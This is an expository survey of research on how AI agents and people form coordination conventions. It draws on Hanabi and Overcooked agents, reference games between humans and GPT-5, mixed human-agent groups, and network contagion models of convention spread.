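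The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A team builds five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight tokens to give a hint that identifies every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good teams use them to convey more than their literal content. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention that a person would be unlikely to guess.

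Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much such habits lower scores. They trained 12 agents by self-play, using a method called SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with one another.

### Other-play and the lever game

The same paper illustrates the problem with a much simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ.

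Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1, because the other lever is worth only 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so two agents trained separately choose the same one only one time in nine and average 0.11. If both had chosen the 0.9 lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

Other-play is a change to self-play that leads agents to the tenth lever:

1. The designer lists the task's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Here these are all the reorderings of the nine equal levers.
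2. In each training game, each player receives its own random relabelling.
3. The players learn whatever scores best when they cannot rely on having the same labels.

Other-play chooses the joint policy π that maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts, and φ(π₂) is the second part after relabelling. If a policy chooses the tenth lever with probability q, its average score is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is 0.11 at q = 0 and reaches a maximum of 0.9 at q = 1. The tenth lever would be the worse choice only if it paid less than 1/9.

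Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the agents share no labels. Schelling's students shared some, which let them settle on Grand Central Terminal. Other-play also cannot help when every option is symmetrical. For example, left and right are mirror images to two drivers who meet on an unmarked road, so agents trained with other-play would match half the time whatever they learn.

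In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, but the numbers are not, because cards have to be played in order. Adding other-play to SAD raised its cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding the task of predicting which cards were playable, instead of other-play, raised it to 17.65. Using both raised it to 22.07, so other-play accounts for only part of the best result.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with near-copies was a poor predictor of its score with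 people.

Other-play fails when a convention does not depend on the listed symmetries. One agent in the study used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling the colours does not prevent this. Results also vary widely between studies. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022), other-play agents scored 23.97 in self-play but only 6.26 in cross-play.

### Off-belief learning

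Suppose a partner in the card game Hanabi hints that a card is green. If both players have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play it". A player who assumes that convention when the partner does not have it may play the wrong card and lose a life. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) prevent such assumptions by having the agent interpret past actions as if a fixed base policy had chosen them, but plan as if everyone will follow the agent's new policy from now on.

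1. The designer chooses a base policy π₀, usually one that acts at random.
2. A belief model learns to estimate a player's hidden cards from what that player has seen, on the assumption that everyone has followed π₀.
3. At each turn in training, the program draws a possible hand from the belief model and simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply.
4. The new policy π₁ shifts towards the moves that do best in these simulations.
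5. To add a layer of interpretation, the designer makes π₁ the new base policy and repeats the process.

A random player would give the same hint whether or not the card was playable, so a level-1 player takes "green" to mean only that the card is green. A level-2 player assumes that hints come from a level-1 player, who tends to share useful facts, so it can infer a little more from them.

The method has only one solution for a given base policy, π₀. The probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where Q(a) is the action's expected score and T is a fixed positive number that controls how much the agent randomises. On the last turn, Q depends only on beliefs about the hidden cards, which π₀ determines. On the turn before, Q also depends on the last turn's policy, which is already settled. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. In self-play,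 by contrast, the best way to use a hint and the best way to read it depend on each other, so many solutions are possible.

In one small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They win 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Agents trained by self-play use the bulb, but "on" means dog in some training runs and cat in others, so when agents from different runs are paired, they win 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest. Agents trained with off-belief learning remove the barrier and earn 5 every time.

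Hu and colleagues' Hanabi scores follow the same pattern. The last column gives scores with a clone, a program trained to imitate recorded human games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a clone of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

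Level 1 agents scored nearly 21 as a team with hardly any conventions. The other-play agents did well with each other partly because they all relied on number hints. When paired with an agent trained to prefer colour hints, they scored 4.05, while level 4 agents scored 21.78 with the same partner.

Off-belief learning is guaranteed to reach a single solution only in games where players take turns. If both players choose at once and the game then ends, there are no past actions to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and could settle on any of the nine levers in the lever game. Designers can get around this by treating one player as if it moved first, but they have to agree on which one, and that agreement is already part of a protocol. Unlike people, off-belief agents also do not adapt to a partner during a game.

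### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to train the agent with many kinds of partner. Most of this research uses Overcooked, the cooking game mentioned earlier. In the standard version, two cooks put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it, in kitchens where they easily get in each other's way.

Carroll and colleagues saw two typical failures in self-play agents. In one kitchen, the agents had learned to use only one of two pots, and they stood waiting for the person to serve soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go only one way round and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The researchers therefore trained a program to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and made it the training partner for a new agent. In a test with 60 people, the new agent did better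 than self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The approach needs human data, and it worked least well where the program imitated people poorly.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did without the recordings. Their method, fictitious co-play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, so that they develop different conventions.
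2. Keep three copies of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training, to represent different levels of skill.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

The separate training is essential, because agents that train together tend to end up playing alike. Including unskilled copies among the practice partners mattered more than the other variations Strouse and colleagues tested. When the new agent was paired with a program that imitated people, the team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. Raising the number of separately trained partners from 4 to 32 increased deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and using 128 added little.

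In an online study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with a human model, and participants preferred that agent. Participants earned an average bonus of $6.74 at 10 cents a soup, which implies that they and their various partners delivered a little over three soups per one-minute game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained on deliberately different conventions, scored significantly above the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, and the margin was only just significant (p = 0.045).

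Training with varied partners helps an agent only if some of them behave like the person it later meets. Every partner in fictitious co-play has learned to pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The agent ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners were also frozen, so they never adapted to it, which leaves it unprepared for the mutual adjustment described in the previous section.

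### Recent methods and how researchers test them

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that training agents with varied partners often fails to prepare them for new ones. They block off some of a task's situations during training, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect play. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both the partners and the surroundings, because a deployed agent will meet unfamiliar people in unfamiliar places. Both papers report better results than the methods they compared against.

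Other researchers try to make the training partners or the signals more human. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) trains agents with simulated partners that have a typical reaction delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds and a limited ability to notice small changes. One partner controls a lander's main engine and the other its side thrusters. Agents trained this way matched the best alternatives in tests with simulated partners, but they have not yet been tested with people. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects. This improved coordination with unfamiliar partners, and it works somewhat like a focal point because any partner can see the objects.

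Cross-play may be too easy a test. Researchers usually produce the agents by running one program several times with different random seeds, whereas agents from unrelated developers would come from different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) made 22 versions of other-play with different technical details for *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, and kept the 11 that learned to play the card game Yokai well enough. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. That is reassuring about other-play in Yokai, but all the agents still shared a training method, and self-play agents in Hanabi did well with near-copies but badly with people.

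### Locating conventions in human and AI play

A low cross-play score shows that two agents have incompatible conventions but not what those conventions are. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found a way to locate them in Hanabi. Whenever someone plays a card, they calculate the exact probability that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. They then compare this literal baseline with what happened:

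convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

A large gap suggests that players get information from sources other than the literal hints. Fukushima and Puphal applied the measure to 9,017 plays by 155 people on a public Hanabi site, and to off-belief agents at levels 1 to 5. The gap was 1.57 percentage points at level 1, 21.68 at level 5, and 26.16 for people. In a second collection of 1,858 human games, the gap was 27.62 points and the pattern across situations was very similar. The gap does not measure skill, since people had a larger gap than level 5 agents but averaged fewer points per game (18.52 versus 24.16).

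People and agents shared their most common convention, which is to play a card immediately after a colour hint. The literal baseline predicted that level-5 agents would fail in 41.1% of these plays, but they failed in 0.8%. The main difference was in what players call a finesse, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. When people played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about another card, the baseline predicted failure 69.6% of the time, but they failed 5.7% of the time. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays and gained little from them.

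The site's community publishes and teaches its conventions. Pairs who had hardly played together still had a gap of 22.1 points, so they coordinated by arriving with the same rules. Level-1 agents can also coordinate with strangers, but they do so by assuming almost no shared rules. Both approaches work within their own group, but a level-1 agent would take a finesse literally. The site's players are also not typical, and a casual player might miss the finesse too.

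A convention can be hard to remove even after researchers have found it. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents often played it a turn later. Blocking the eight situations that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 1.84 points when done all at once, but the losses from blocking them one at a time added up to only 0.77 points.

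The study also raises doubts about the stand-ins researchers use for people. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games. It learned the common response to colour hints, with a gap of 59.9 points in one such situation, slightly above level 5's. But after a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. A clone of level-5 play, trained on a similar amount of data, kept most of level 5's habits, so the human clone probably failed because these plays are rare in human games.

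The test may have caused part of that failure. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with a level-5 agent. That agent does not use the finesse, so even an expert human would expect finesses and misread its hints. The stand-ins in a 2025 benchmark called AH2AC2 learned from 147,621 games and had further training, but nobody has yet checked them in this way. Still, a good score with a clone, such as the 16.76 for off-belief agents, is weak evidence of how an agent would do with people, because the clone may have missed some of their conventions.

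### Right of way

On the road, a misread signal can cause a collision. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied right of way with a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Their paths cross, and each player can speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some for time spent changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. In a collision, the pedestrian ends with −150 and the vehicle with −100. An average round lasts about six seconds.

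From 3,456 rounds between 96 people, Yang and colleagues identified three norms that distinguish good crossings from bad ones:

- **Outcome predictability:** It becomes clear early who will go first. They measure uncertainty by the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the estimated probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the vehicle does, or that they collide. In good crossings it falls quickly.
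- **Value alignment:** One player claims priority and the other yields. Each player's behaviour gets an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in good crossings the two angles add up to about 90°. A lower sum means both are pushing ahead, and a higher one means both are holding back.
- **Advantage awareness:** The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first. When these are equal, the vehicle more often does, since the pedestrian has more to lose.

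Yang and colleagues had five language models take over from one of the players at 6,924 moments in the recorded games. Given only a description of the task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick raised the estimated risk of collision above the human level without becoming more likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite increased both the risk and its chance of crossing first, while GPT-5.4-Mini reduced both. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move had led it to take turns in a repeated game, but a similar instruction did not significantly reduce collision risk here. Telling the models to put safety first did reduce the risk significantly, but it made them too timid. With the three norms in the prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama fell below the human level of risk while crossing first about as often as people.

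Even these small models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained fast programs to copy DeepSeek's choices under each prompt and tested those with people. With the norms, the combined score of a person and a program was nearly four times as high as with the plain description, and 43% higher than when two people had played each other. It was only 12% higher than with the safety-first prompt. One player or the other gets the bonus for crossing first in every successful round, so the combined score depends only on avoiding collisions and unnecessary changes of speed, and caution alone achieves much of that.

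The norms also helped copies of the same program coordinate with each other. Copies that ignored who had the advantage scored lower because they had no basis for taking different roles. Programs trained just to imitate people did worse than the program with the norms. Training them on only the best human crossings made them worse still, perhaps because those examples didn't include anyone recovering from a bad start.

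The game's players tended to let the vehicle go first when neither had an advantage, but on real streets, traffic law gives pedestrians priority at many crossings. A car that learned its norms from people's behavior could therefore learn to push in front of pedestrians who have the right of way. Norms can also be local, as at the road narrowing that Quante and colleagues observed.

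## Why people and language models struggle to build shared terms

The players in the crossing game had about six seconds and could signal only by moving. Partners who can talk and keep working together, by contrast, can develop conventions. Two mechanics who handle the same odd-shaped part every day, for example, will soon name it. People do this with little effort, and recent language models do something similar with copies of themselves, but a person and a model do it much less well together.

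### The reference game

Psychologists use reference games to study how partners build shared names. In these games, a director describes a figure and a matcher picks it out from a set. The figures are usually tangrams, which are silhouettes made from a few geometric shapes and have no established names. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 tangrams in different orders, and the director described each one so that the matcher could arrange theirs in the same order. Each pair did this six times. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and pairs misplaced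 only 2% of the figures.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening of descriptions as joint work. The director proposes a description, the matcher accepts it or asks for more, and they move on once both believe that the matcher has understood. Later descriptions can then rely on what the matcher has already accepted. By the last round, the pair had names that worked regardless of which figures remained, so having fewer figures left to confuse made little difference to the length of a description. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive figure in the first round but only 0.4 fewer in the last, although the number of remaining figures shrank just as fast.

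*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) repeated the test with 83 pairs who typed their messages. Directors shortened a description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after a mistake. The names became stable within each pair but differed between pairs, so they had the stability and arbitrariness that Lewis required of a convention. Earlier experiments had found that such names do not carry over to a new matcher, so the director and the new matcher have to build them again.

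### GPT-5 with people and with itself

In an experiment with 109 people, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Each pair shared a grid of ten tangrams and played 50 turns in five blocks, with every figure coming up once per block. On each turn, the director sent a description, the matcher chose a figure, and both then saw whether the choice was right. Partners swapped roles after each turn. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the people, plus some on formatting. Nobody told the people what kind of partner they had.

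| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

Word overlap between successive descriptions of a figure, measured as the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both, rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs but only to 0.30 in mixed pairs. Pairs of GPT-5 copies reached about twice the human level.

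The two copies of GPT-5 started out almost as badly as the mixed pairs, so GPT-5's first descriptions were hard even for GPT-5 to understand. But they reached 86% in the second block, so they learned from the feedback, and they did it without inventing short names. Only 5% of their descriptions were analogies such as "the ice skater", compared with 68% in human pairs, and most of the rest at least partly listed shapes and positions. This works for a model because it can look back at every earlier message and has no reason to keep its messages short.

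People paired with GPT-5 often proposed names that it did not adopt, and they wrote longer descriptions for it than for one another. Directors generally reused more of a description's words after it had succeeded. GPT-5 did this with a copy of itself but showed no significant sign of doing so with a human matcher.

### Making the model write like a person

The simplest explanation for these results is style, since long geometric descriptions are tiring to read and hard to shorten. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared three groups: 39 sessions with this "humanlike" prompt, 39 with the original prompt, and 32 between two people.

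With the new humanlike prompt, descriptions in mixed pairs were no longer significantly longer than those in human pairs. Accuracy was slightly better than with the original prompt (p = 0.04), but the rise in overlap was not significant. Both stayed clearly below the level of human pairs. Participants could not reliably tell whether their partner was a person. Of those who played with the new prompt, 59% thought it was a person, compared with 12% for the original prompt and 84% for real people.

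The experiment shows that mixed pairs don't fail only because the model writes too much. It also weakens two other explanations, because GPT-5 now used analogies about as often as people did (53% of descriptions, with another 30% mixed) and again reused more words after a success. Two copies of GPT-5 given the same prompt were brief, consistent and accurate. GPT-5 could therefore do what building conventions seems to require, but it still built them poorly with people. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to build conventions belongs to a pair rather than an individual, and that partners must interpret the figures in compatible ways from the start.

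### Whether the results hold up

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran a similar test with GPT-5.2 and 89 pairs. They used photographs of baskets instead of tangrams, kept each partner in one role for four rounds, and let partners chat freely. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve. Mixed pairs therefore also failed with images other than tangrams, with a model other than GPT-5, and when partners could ask questions. But the samples were small (17 pairs with an AI director and 22 with a human one), and part of the decline occurred because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later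 rounds. The researchers had also turned off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly.

The two studies disagreed about pairs of AI agents, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 77% in the basket game. Members of both teams investigated the disagreement in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of GPT-5.2 and of GPT-5.5 played 40 sessions of the basket game. Models told generally to be informative but concise stayed wordy, at 1,251 words per round for GPT-5.2 and 710 for GPT-5.5. Telling them to use as few words as possible cut this by 63% and 76%, respectively. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the prompts, which plausibly explain the difference in length but not in accuracy, since accuracy was now high with both prompts. The new study also showed the models the pictures from earlier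 rounds, which the first basket study had not done, and this seems a likelier reason why accuracy no longer fell.

It is also unclear how much of the vocabulary AI pairs share comes from playing together. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs. They also built artificial pairs by combining turns from two real pairs about the same figure at a similar stage of the game. If partners develop their own names for figures, wording should match less in the artificial pairs. For people, shared terms almost disappeared in the artificial pairs. GPT-5 agents shared terms about 98% of the time in both real and artificial pairs, so most of their shared vocabulary existed before they played together. However, some overlap is hard to avoid in turns of around 59 words, and each figure came up fewer than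 two times on average, which left little opportunity to develop a name. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the copies must have learned something to get from 56% to 99%, but it was probably which description went with which figure, more than any new vocabulary.

### From pairs to groups

In a group, a name also has to spread from one pair to the next. Groups made up only of people or only of AI agents can reach a common name this way. To study mixed groups, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B into groups of 24. Everyone in a group described the same tangram for 40 rounds, each time with a new random partner. Partners each wrote one sentence, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more for higher scores. They knew that some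 partners might be AI agents, but not how many or which.

The researchers used software to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Consensus is the average similarity between the final sentences of all possible pairs in the group:

C = average over all pairs (i, j) of cos(e_i, e_j),

where e_i is the vector for participant i's sentence, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

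| AI agents | People | Final consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | about 0.75 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 |

A few agents strengthened the consensus, intermediate shares weakened it, and a large share restored it. With three agents, the group settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", but with 18 it settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A language model rated how much the final sentences relied on real-world analogies, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. In every group that was at least one-third agents, people moved towards the agents' initial wording significantly more than agents moved towards theirs. People also agreed less with the group's final description when agents were in the majority.

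Some of this pattern follows from the mix of pairs. A group of 24 has 276 possible pairs, and with 12 people and 12 agents, 144 of these are mixed. If each side keeps to its own wording, the average across pairs has to drop. With 18 agents and six people, 153 pairs consist of two agents. The agents wrote much alike before the game began, so the average would recover somewhat even if the people never changed a word. However, the six people did change their wording, and the mix of pairs doesn't explain that change.

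Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in two habits, adoption and persistence. Adoption is how much closer a participant's sentence gets to a partner's after they meet, and persistence is how similar a participant's sentence is to their own previous one. People adopted more than agents did in the first 20 rounds, and people's behaviour changed more over the game. Because the agents changed comparatively little, people seeking agreement tended to end up with sentences like those the agents were already using.

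To test this, the researchers changed the agents' instructions in groups that were one-third agents. They tracked consensus, along with the agents' contribution to the group's concepts divided by their contribution to its words.

| Agents in the group (one third) | Consensus | Concepts-to-words ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate partners | no significant change | 0.34 |
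| Told to keep their own wording | 9.6% lower | 1.30 |
| Weaker model, no special instruction | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents thus reduced consensus and had more influence on the ideas behind it. Imitative agents had less influence, but consensus did not recover. Surprisingly, the last row shows that when the researchers replaced the agents' model with a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, consensus rose above that of the all-human group. They attribute this to the smaller model's inability to keep its wording steady, which left people with no stable wording to drift towards, so they converged among themselves. This explanation is probably incomplete, because more than half the pairs in the average include an agent, and erratic agents would have lowered it. The weaker agents most likely ended up writing like the people around them. Either way, upgrading a group's agents could make it harder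 for the group to agree on terms.

All these figures come from one group per condition, with 127 people across eight groups. Members of a group influence one another, so we can't infer from a low p-value within one group that another group with the same mix would behave the same way. The 75% group had only six people. The participants were recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, the tangram was the same throughout, and Qwen2.5 is an old model. The task had no right answer, so the experiment measured whether people wrote similar sentences, not whether they understood each other. The rise and fall is plausible, but it could easily happen at different shares elsewhere.

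### What keeps people and models apart

One proposed cause is that models do not build on what has worked. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 failed to do this with people in particular, which made the explanation plausible. In the second experiment, GPT-5 did build on what had worked, but accuracy still lagged, so the explanation can account for only part of the problem.

People's attitudes may also matter. Chen and colleagues later showed participants some of their own rounds and asked how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. They were less willing, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI agent. They were more willing when the sentence was close to the group's average, which suggests pressure to conform. In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance disappeared. Conformity could explain why a human minority gives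 in to a majority of agents, but it can't explain the results for pairs, which have no majority. Reluctance doesn't explain those results well either, since most people who played with the humanlike GPT-5 believed it was human.

The explanation that people and models perceive images differently has better support. *SceneGram* (2025) notes that people may see the same tangram as a crab, a sink or a spaceship, and finds that models do not reproduce this variety. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on messages from human games with 12 tangrams. Without any history, the models did little better than chance (one in twelve), while people who had not played did much better from the start. The models also struggled with different items than people did. Their accuracy on individual items correlated with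 people's at 0.10 to 0.27, while two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.42.

Most of the models reached about 80% accuracy when given the earlier rounds of the same game with the right answers, but only 30% to 50% when given history from other games. A model can therefore learn a pair's private names even if it would never have thought of them. In the first block of the experiment by Jones and colleagues, two copies of GPT-5 got only 56% right, even though they presumably perceive a figure identically. So if perceiving figures the same way helps, it must help mostly with learning from feedback.

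AI partners may also have trouble with each other when their training differs. In the first basket study, Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. Accuracy in the last round was 50% with Gemini 3 Pro, and either 8% or 63% with Claude Opus 4.5, depending on which model directed. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 77%. The researchers ran each combination only once or twice, but the results resemble the low cross-play scores of Hanabi agents that had trained separately.

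The remaining explanation is that longer messages take a model no extra effort. This accounts well for the wordiness. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) found that models could follow a partner's shortened descriptions but shortened their own only under heavy prompting, and newer models still behave this way. The humanlike prompt showed that brevity alone is not enough. A person usually shortens a name once the partner has understood it, whereas an instruction to get shorter over time applies even if the partner is confused.

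Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, built that condition into training:

1. A speaker model writes four descriptions of the same picture, given the game so far.
2. A listener model guesses the picture from each description.
3. The shortest description that led to a correct guess counts as better than every longer one and every one that failed.
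4. The speaker model trains on these comparisons.

When the trained model played with human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, and success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Both parts of the reward were necessary, since a model trained only for success wrote messages that got 7% longer during the game, and one trained only for brevity was harder to understand.

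This is the most promising remedy so far, and it needed no recordings of multi-round conversations between people. But the task was easier than the others, with four pictures at a time. The model always spoke and the person listened, so the model never had to adopt a name that a person had proposed, which GPT-5 often failed to do.

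## How conventions spread through a network

In the tangram groups of 24, everyone could meet everyone, so any member could pass a new name directly to any other. But most people and AI agents deal with a limited set of regular partners. For example, a supplier's ordering agent exchanges data with the same few customers every week, so it needs the format they use, even if another format is more popular elsewhere. Who meets whom therefore affects which convention a population adopts and whether it settles on only one.

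### The threshold for adopting a convention

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studied players who choose between two actions and must use the same one with all their neighbours (the partners they deal with directly). In each round, every player makes the best reply to what the neighbours did in the round before. Suppose two companies that trade with each other each gain a if both use the old data format, b if both use the new one, and nothing if their formats differ. If a share s of a company's partners use the new format, that format earns the company b × s per partner on average, and the old one earns it a × (1 − s). The new format is at least as good once s reaches the threshold

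q = a / (a + b).

In a hypothetical network of eight companies, A, B, C and D form a chain in which each trades with the next. E, F, G and H all trade with one another, and D also trades with E. A and B start using the new format.

| Company | Partners | Share of partners already using the new format | New worth 4, old worth 1 (q = 1/5) | New worth 3, old worth 2 (q = 2/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
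| C | B, D | 1/2 | adopts | adopts |
| D | C, E | 1/2 | adopts | adopts |
| E | D, F, G, H | 1/4 | adopts | keeps the old format |
| F, G and H | E and one another | 1/3 if E has adopted | adopt | keep the old format |

A format worth 4 reaches everyone, but a format worth 3 stops between D and E. E earns 6 with the old format and would earn 3 by switching alone, although it would earn 12 if all eight companies used the new one. D will not return to the old format either, so both conventions persist. Persuading E alone to switch would not help, because F, G and H would keep the old format and E would soon return to it. Persuading E and F together would be enough to get G and H to switch too.

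Cohesion, Morris's term for what protects such a cluster, is the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the cluster. E has the smallest share here, with three of its four neighbours inside, so the cohesion is 3/4. A new convention cannot enter a cluster whose cohesion is greater than 1 − q.

For infinitely large networks, Morris calculated the highest q at which a convention can still spread from a finite group to everyone. It is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a square grid where each player has four neighbours, and 3/8 if diagonal neighbours count too. If players form teams of m, and each deals with everyone in their team and one person in each of two adjacent teams, the limit is 1/(m + 1). With teams of nine, a new convention would therefore have to be worth nine times as much as the old one to spread.

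The limit is at most 1/2 in every network. In the earlier stag hunt, the threshold was 3/4 for stag and so 1/4 for hare. Two neighbours who start hunting hares can therefore convert a whole line of stag hunters, but no finite group of stag hunters can convert a large population of hare hunters, however its members are connected.

A convention also has to spread fairly slowly to succeed in this way. If it reaches many new people quickly, they will have little to do with one another, and each will be surrounded by partners who have not adopted it.

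Two features of AI agents could change these results. First, a software update can convert agents throughout a network at once. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that on the grid with four neighbours, the limit rises from 1/4 to 1/2 if the first adopters are scattered at random, since chance will put enough of them together somewhere. Even then, tight teams keep their old convention. Second, software can often handle two formats, whereas Morris's players must pick one. If E could read both, it could trade with D and still suit F, G and H. This would remove the mismatch at the boundary but also give F, G and H even less reason to switch.

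### Conventions among copies of a language model

The naming game is a simple model of how a population arrives at a shared name. Each agent keeps a list of words for an object. A speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and says it to a hearer. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it to its list. The population eventually settles on one word, even though no agent sees the whole population.

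Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with 24 copies of a language model. They repeatedly paired two copies at random. Each copy chose one of ten letters, shown in shuffled order with a record of its own last five rounds. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a population.

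For each of the four models tested, groups of agents settled on one letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did so within 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24. The simple naming game produced a similar curve, which suggests that reaching a convention in this setting takes very little intelligence.

Individual agents' choices were less useful for predicting which letter won. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents without any history chose each about half the time, but all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents, all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents settled on M. Claude's groups split 26 to 14. This is weak evidence of bias, since fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

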